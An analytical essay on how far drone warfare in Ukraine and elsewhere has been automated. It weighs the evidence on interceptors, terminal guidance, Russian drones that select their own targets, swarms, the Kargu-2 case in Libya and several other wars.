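Navies were letting computers fire at incoming missiles long before small drones came into use. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, finds, tracks and shoots at missiles by itself once its crew switches it to automatic. Navies accept this because a sailor could not aim by hand in the few seconds available.

Interceptor drones face a similar shortage of time. Kryzhanivska reports that the Geran-5 K5-K, a newer version of Russia's jet-powered drone, cruises at more than 450 kilometres an hour. If an interceptor flies at it head-on at 300 kilometres an hour, the two close at 208 metres a second and cover the last 500 metres in 2.4 seconds. They close 21 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second on the pilot's link, and much more while the pilot reacts. An onboard computer that processes 30 images a second can correct the course about every 7 metres.

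Targets are also easier to identify against the sky. The K5-K has a wingspan of 3 metres, so from 500 metres it looks as small on a basic FPV camera as a truck does. But a clear sky usually contains nothing else that could be mistaken for it. Clouds and birds can still make it harder to identify.

Auterion's Skynode S computer runs software for both interception and ground attack, according to Rozouvan, and The Fourth Law sells a detection module for interceptors. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that Poland and Romania were introducing Merops, an American interceptor system already used by Ukraine, whose software can navigate when jamming cuts its communications. In systems like these, people normally decide that an aircraft is hostile and launch the interceptor, and the computer helps with the chase. The timing of the chase and the background behind the target are strong reasons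 to automate it, but few published figures compare automatic and manual interceptors.

Shooting down drones endangers few bystanders in the air, but falling debris can kill people on the ground. When Russian drones attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026, debris killed two people in the Holosiivskyi district, according to the mayor, Vitali Klitschko, quoted in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10* (Heins, 2026). Debris falls whether a person or a computer steers the interceptor, so this danger is a weak argument against automation. The risk of mistaken identity is a stronger one, because Patriot missiles killed three people that way in 2003.

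### Vehicles and soldiers under jamming

In July 2026, Ukraine began to receive 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with Skynode S, one of the largest dated deliveries of terminal guidance. Rozouvan reports that workers in Germany fit the Skynode computers to the drones and that a defence source expected deliveries to take several months. A company representative and the defence source both confirmed the delivery, but neither gave hit rates. The delivery therefore shows that the German government was willing to pay for terminal guidance in bulk, but not how often the guidance works.

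The Bumblebee drone is more autonomous, though it isn't clear by how much. It is made by Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt, and soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade spoke in March 2026 about using it. LB.ua reports that the drone's software picks out a particular target from a database, locks on and guides the drone to impact, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

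"Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finishes an attack on a target somebody has marked (terminal guidance), or that it searches an area and chooses its own target, which would make it a fully autonomous weapon. A database of targets would be useful in both cases. The brigade may have changed its mind since Ihor Raikov said that only a person could find well-hidden troops, or it may use the software where targets are visible and leave the hidden ones to people.

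Full autonomy in Ukraine's own attacks is less well documented. Alexander Kokhanovskyy's test near Bakhmut with ten self-directed drones became widely known in June 2026. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, quotes a drone maker as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The test had three reported hits, fewer than the average of four that Jajcay's team scored with ten drones flown by hand. The conditions may have been harder, but the result gave commanders no obvious reason to stop using pilots.

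The evidence is also indirect, since finding the two soldiers' bodies afterwards doesn't by itself prove what killed them. Internetua, drawing on reports in Ars Technica and New Scientist, calls the test a one-off and says it is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with pilots. It also quotes a Ukrainian commander whose pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

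Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the newspaper this in July 2026. In October, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) still reported Ukrainian soldiers saying that people decide whether to attack. Both accounts can be true if the trials in Crimea are separate from what ordinary units do. Crimea is far from most Ukrainian crews, so a pilot's link is harder to maintain there than at the front.

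### Russian drones without a control antenna

In May 2025 Ukrainian specialists reported that a small Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. A description published by Ukraine's military intelligence the next month said the drone's computer used a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and machine vision. The module is powerful enough to run a target recogniser, but that doesn't show how often the V2U chose a target correctly, or whether it selected its own targets in most of its attacks.

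A year later the same arrangement appeared on the Molniya, a cheaper and more common aircraft. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that a Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian site with only a camera and a computer on board. He called this "a bad sign", RBC-Ukraine reported, because he had seen identical equipment on the V2U. Two days later Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that the new Molniyas might escape early warning because many detectors pick up a drone's radio signals.

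On 6 July one of them killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. According to the fullest account of the attack, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick the final target. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching one.

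Early reports left open whether the software had mistaken the petrol station for a military target. On this account it probably hadn't, because people had chosen the station. The deaths resulted from that choice and from a failure to avoid a wall. Even perfect target recognition would have endangered the same civilians, because it would have helped the drone hit a propane tank near them.

It also makes the label "fully autonomous" debatable. A drone that goes to one chosen petrol station and picks a propane tank there might still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but not if its software would have attacked any fuel tank it met on the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians, a description that is accurate whether the drone was semi-autonomous or fully autonomous.

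Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and other Molniyas that had struck the city, some of which had failed to explode and were largely intact. Meduza lists what they found.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator's link | Nobody steered the drone by radio | Control by cable, or a flight to fixed coordinates |
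| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | No live video by radio | How the drones stayed together |
| A Jetson Orin module | Enough computing power to recognise objects | Whether it chose targets or only navigated |
| Stored pictures of the ground | Navigation by camera | Choice of target |
| Code listing types of target | Training to find and attack those objects | What the software chose on 6 July |

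The missing antenna doesn't by itself show that the drone was autonomous, because fibre-optic drones don't need one either, and Russia flies Molniyas by cable. But a cable needs a heavy spool, which investigators should have noticed in an intact wreck, and the published accounts mention none. The code is the best evidence. Investigators could read it and the stored pictures because the module wasn't encrypted.

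Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. Reporters from The New York Times saw two of the wrecked drones and photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. The newspaper's article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, according to Meduza. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) presents the AI's choice of target as Ukraine's conclusion. The investigators belong to one side of the war, but their account is detailed and fits the hardware that reporters saw. It is good evidence that Russia had built drones to choose targets, but weaker evidence that the AI chose the target in the fatal strike.

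Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, sending them in waves. A large city has many buildings and vehicles for the software to sort through, and an attacker willing to hit the wrong ones can learn from every flight.

### The strike on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia sent 35 jet-powered drones into Ukraine in daylight, almost all of them aimed at Kyiv. Heins reports that they killed 10 people, injured 59 and damaged nearly 40 residential buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy. Ukraine's Air Force said most appeared to be Geran-5s, and a photograph shows a jet engine from one of the drones lying in front of the embassy.

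An aircraft can be identified from its engine, but this doesn't establish what software it was running. Ukraine's military intelligence had examined the Geran-5 K5-K before the strike and published its findings in November. According to Kryzhanivska, the findings concern Susanin, which guides the drone to a preselected location, a task that doesn't require software that can tell a bus from an army truck.

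Several people have since claimed that Russian drones can choose their own targets. The military analyst Oleh Katkov told 24 Канал that the Geran-5 can search an area for objects in its database and attack them without an operator, and that Russia trains the drone's software to recognise cars and city transport. Katkov thought this explained the hits near the opera house and a shopping centre, but cited no wreckage as evidence. Burnt-out cars don't prove that software targeted them, because falling debris can also set cars on fire, as Klitschko said it did in a central Kyiv car park.

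Beskrestnov, who now advises the president, gave the Financial Times a more specific account. When jamming affects one of these drones, its standard program keeps it looking for a target "as long as it has fuel". A different program makes it strike wherever it is. Only the first program needs machine vision to recognise a target, although the results in a crowded city may look much the same.

His explanation also implies that the drones that went astray were probably using satellite navigation or an operator's link for at least part of the flight. A drone that navigates purely by camera wouldn't lose its way when satellite signals are jammed.

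Jamming such a drone may move the explosion without preventing it, so over a city it is no longer enough for defenders to make a long-range drone miss. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare can neither bring the drones down nor redirect them, and that all the missiles that work against them are imported.

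Another explanation for the daylight attacks is that Russia is using Kyiv to test its software. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent at the capital by day within 48 hours. Luzghin argues that Russia is adjusting its camera guidance and studying the results in videos that residents post. Such testing could explain the timing, because ordinary cameras work better in daylight, although analysts consider the drones more effective at night. But Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the Financial Times that the attacks on central Kyiv reflect a change in Russian tactics and a greater willingness to take risks. Attacks meant to frighten people would also work better by day, when the streets are full.

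None of these accounts cites software recovered from a drone that hit Kyiv on 2 December. The drones very likely navigated automatically, given what Ukrainian intelligence found in the same family of drones. They plausibly also chose their targets automatically, since Russia had apparently put target-selection software on the Molniya months earlier, but the evidence is mostly Ukrainian officials' and analysts' descriptions of how the drones behave.

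### Ground robots and groups of drones

Ground robots have spread quickly with very little autonomy. Mukhina (2026), in *War's next tech leap*, reports that Fedorov launched an "Army of Robots" in September 2026 to put machines in the deadliest jobs at the front. Since 2024, some Ukrainian units have used a ground robot that carries a machine gun and daylight and thermal cameras on a tracked or wheeled platform. Its operator aims and fires with a tablet from a dugout that may be hundreds of metres away.

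A remotely controlled ground robot keeps the soldier out of danger while still letting the soldier make the decisions, which removes one of the usual arguments for autonomy. Because the operator is nearby, the control signal can overpower a distant jammer, or the operator can use a cable. If the robot loses its link, it can stop and wait for the signal to return, whereas an FPV drone with a few minutes of battery left has to hit something, land or crash. Driving is also harder for a computer than flying because the ground is full of mud, craters and wire. Soldiers' accounts of these robots are good evidence that remote control is useful, but they don't show that more autonomy would fail.

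Armies have a stronger reason to automate groups of drones, because one pilot can't steer six aircraft at once. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit using software from the company Swarmer, usually with three drones. One scouted the route, and the other two set the timing and order of their bomb drops between themselves. People chose the target area and approved the attack. The officer interviewed said the work took three people instead of nine. If that saving is typical, it helps a short-handed army more than a few extra percentage points of accuracy would.

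The six Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia flew as a group, but Ukrainian officials said none was transmitting, so they couldn't have been sharing targets or dividing up the work by radio. Self-guided drones launched along the same route form a group without any coordination, but two of them may then attack the same tank while a third flies past the next one.

### What the accepted tasks have in common

The table compares the tasks by what the computer has taken over.

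| Task | The computer's part | The person's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range strikes on fixed sites | Flight, sometimes the final approach | Chooses the site before launch | Strong for flight, thin for the final approach |
| Interception | The last seconds of the chase | Identifies the intruder and launches | Good reasons, few published results |
| Attacks on vehicles under jamming | The last few hundred metres | Marks the target | Strong for adoption, mixed for results |
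| Russian attacks on cities | Flight, probably the choice of target on arrival | Chooses the site or area | Fairly good for Zaporizhzhia, weak for Kyiv |
| Ground robots | Little | Drives, aims and fires | Soldiers' accounts of remote control |
| Groups of drones | Spacing, timing and division of work | Chooses the area and approves the attack | A few units' accounts |

The lack of a usable link to the operator comes closest to a common cause. It explains the autonomy in long-range flight and terminal guidance, and why ground robots, whose operators are close by, have stayed under manual control. It doesn't explain the autonomy in interception, where the link may work perfectly but the pilot is too slow.

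Autonomy is safer when targets appear against a plain background with few bystanders nearby, as they do in the sky. A refinery is also easier for software to recognize because it has a distinctive shape. Soldiers in trenches are harder to identify because they hide, and the software has to distinguish them from ruins and trees. This is consistent with the slow progress of drones that hunt infantry by themselves.

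An attacker may pay for an expensive autonomous guidance system to hit a valuable target such as a refinery, but the target's value also gives the attacker more reason to use a skilled crew when the link to the drone allows it. No attacker would pay for either to hit a cheap truck.

Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv are exceptions to the pattern of few bystanders. Both cities are full of civilians, but the evidence for Russian drones that choose targets is concentrated there. Molfar and AIN explain this by arguing that errors are tolerable because the drones are cheap and numerous. Even if the software is wrong 25% of the time, they argue, the number of drones makes up for it.

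That is right if the attacker counts only the hits. With an error rate of 25%, each hit takes 1.33 drones on average instead of one, which an attacker can easily afford if the drones are cheap. But the drones that miss still explode somewhere. If 35 drones with that error rate all reached a city, about nine would hit something their makers didn't intend. An army defending its own towns has to count those nine as losses, while an attacker willing to hit petrol stations and city streets may not. Russia's use of autonomy over cities may therefore show only that Russia needs less reliability than Ukraine does, and doesn't show that Russian software has become reliable.

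### Libya and the Kargu-2

The most famous case outside Ukraine is from Libya in 2020, when Turkey was supporting the government in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack quadcopter.

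The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It did not report that a robot had killed people on its own decision, although many newspapers took the passage to describe the first such case. It named nobody whom a Kargu-2 had killed and described no particular attack in which one had chosen its target. In the sentence about the attacks, the panel also included ordinary remotely piloted drones and other attack drones, and wrote that they engaged the troops "remotely", which fits a person at the controls at least as well as an autonomous weapon.

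Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2021 that autonomous use was quite possible but that much about the incident remained unclear. Soon afterwards, the head of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said it couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had a commercial interest in saying so, but the panel had published nothing that contradicted it.

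Investigators could read the software of the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but the public evidence from Libya covers only what the Kargu-2 was capable of. A drone able to attack without a link to its operator may still have had one. The Libyan case therefore can't support the claim that autonomous weapons were already working well in 2020.

### Four other wars

If jamming is the main reason armies adopt autonomy, armies that face little jamming should be expected to keep their pilots. The war over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020 is consistent with this. Azerbaijan destroyed much of Armenia's armour and air defence with Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which crews fly from the ground, and with Israeli attack drones such as the Harop. An operator normally picks the Harop's target from its video, although the drone can also home in on a radar by itself. Gustav Gressel, an analyst at the European Council on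 Foreign Relations, wrote in November 2020 that Armenia had no jammer able to cut the links between the drones and their ground stations. Azerbaijan therefore had little to gain from removing the operators.

In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government after the 2021 coup built a fleet of radio-controlled commercial quadcopters and farm drones. They had early successes, notably in the offensive of October 2023. ACLED, an organisation that collects data on armed conflicts, reported in July 2025 that the military had since caught up with jammers and more drones of its own, while restrictions on Chinese exports made parts harder for its opponents to get. These groups had a reason to want drones that could operate despite jamming, but they were struggling to get ordinary ones.

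The war in Sudan is an example of greater autonomy in long-range strikes. For several days in May 2025, drones struck fuel depots, the airport and other sites in Port Sudan, the army's temporary capital. The army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it has fought since 2023, whose territory was hundreds of kilometres away. One-way drones can reach fixed sites like these by flying to coordinates entered before launch. The army also has Turkish and Iranian drones that crews fly from the ground. Both sides depend on foreign suppliers, who therefore partly determine how the drones are controlled.

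The jamming is much stronger in Lebanon. Israel has disrupted satellite navigation over its north and across the border since October 2023, and its military said this was to counter attacks. Hezbollah has long used one-way drones that fly a programmed route. It later adopted fibre-optic drones for shorter-range attacks, as the RUSI study of their spread describes. Like Russia in 2024, it responded to strong jamming by protecting the pilot's link with a cable.

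| War | Control method | Jamming | Supply | Likely reason for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Crews on the ground, operators choosing targets | Weak | Turkey and Israel | The links worked |
| Myanmar, since 2021 | Mostly pilots using radio | Growing | Commercial drones and Chinese parts | Cheap and available |
| Sudan, since 2023 | Crews, and preset coordinates at long range | Poorly documented | Foreign suppliers | Distance to the target |
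| Lebanon, since 2023 | Preset routes, later also fibre-optic cable | Strong | Iranian designs and commercial parts | Resistance to jamming |

The reasons in the last column are partly inferences, because none of these forces has published an explanation of its choice. A comparison of four wars also can't separate the effects of jamming from those of money, since the forces that faced the most jamming were also among the poorest. Still, strong jamming was followed in Lebanon by the use of cable-controlled drones, and in Myanmar by a shortage of drones that guidance software would not have fixed.
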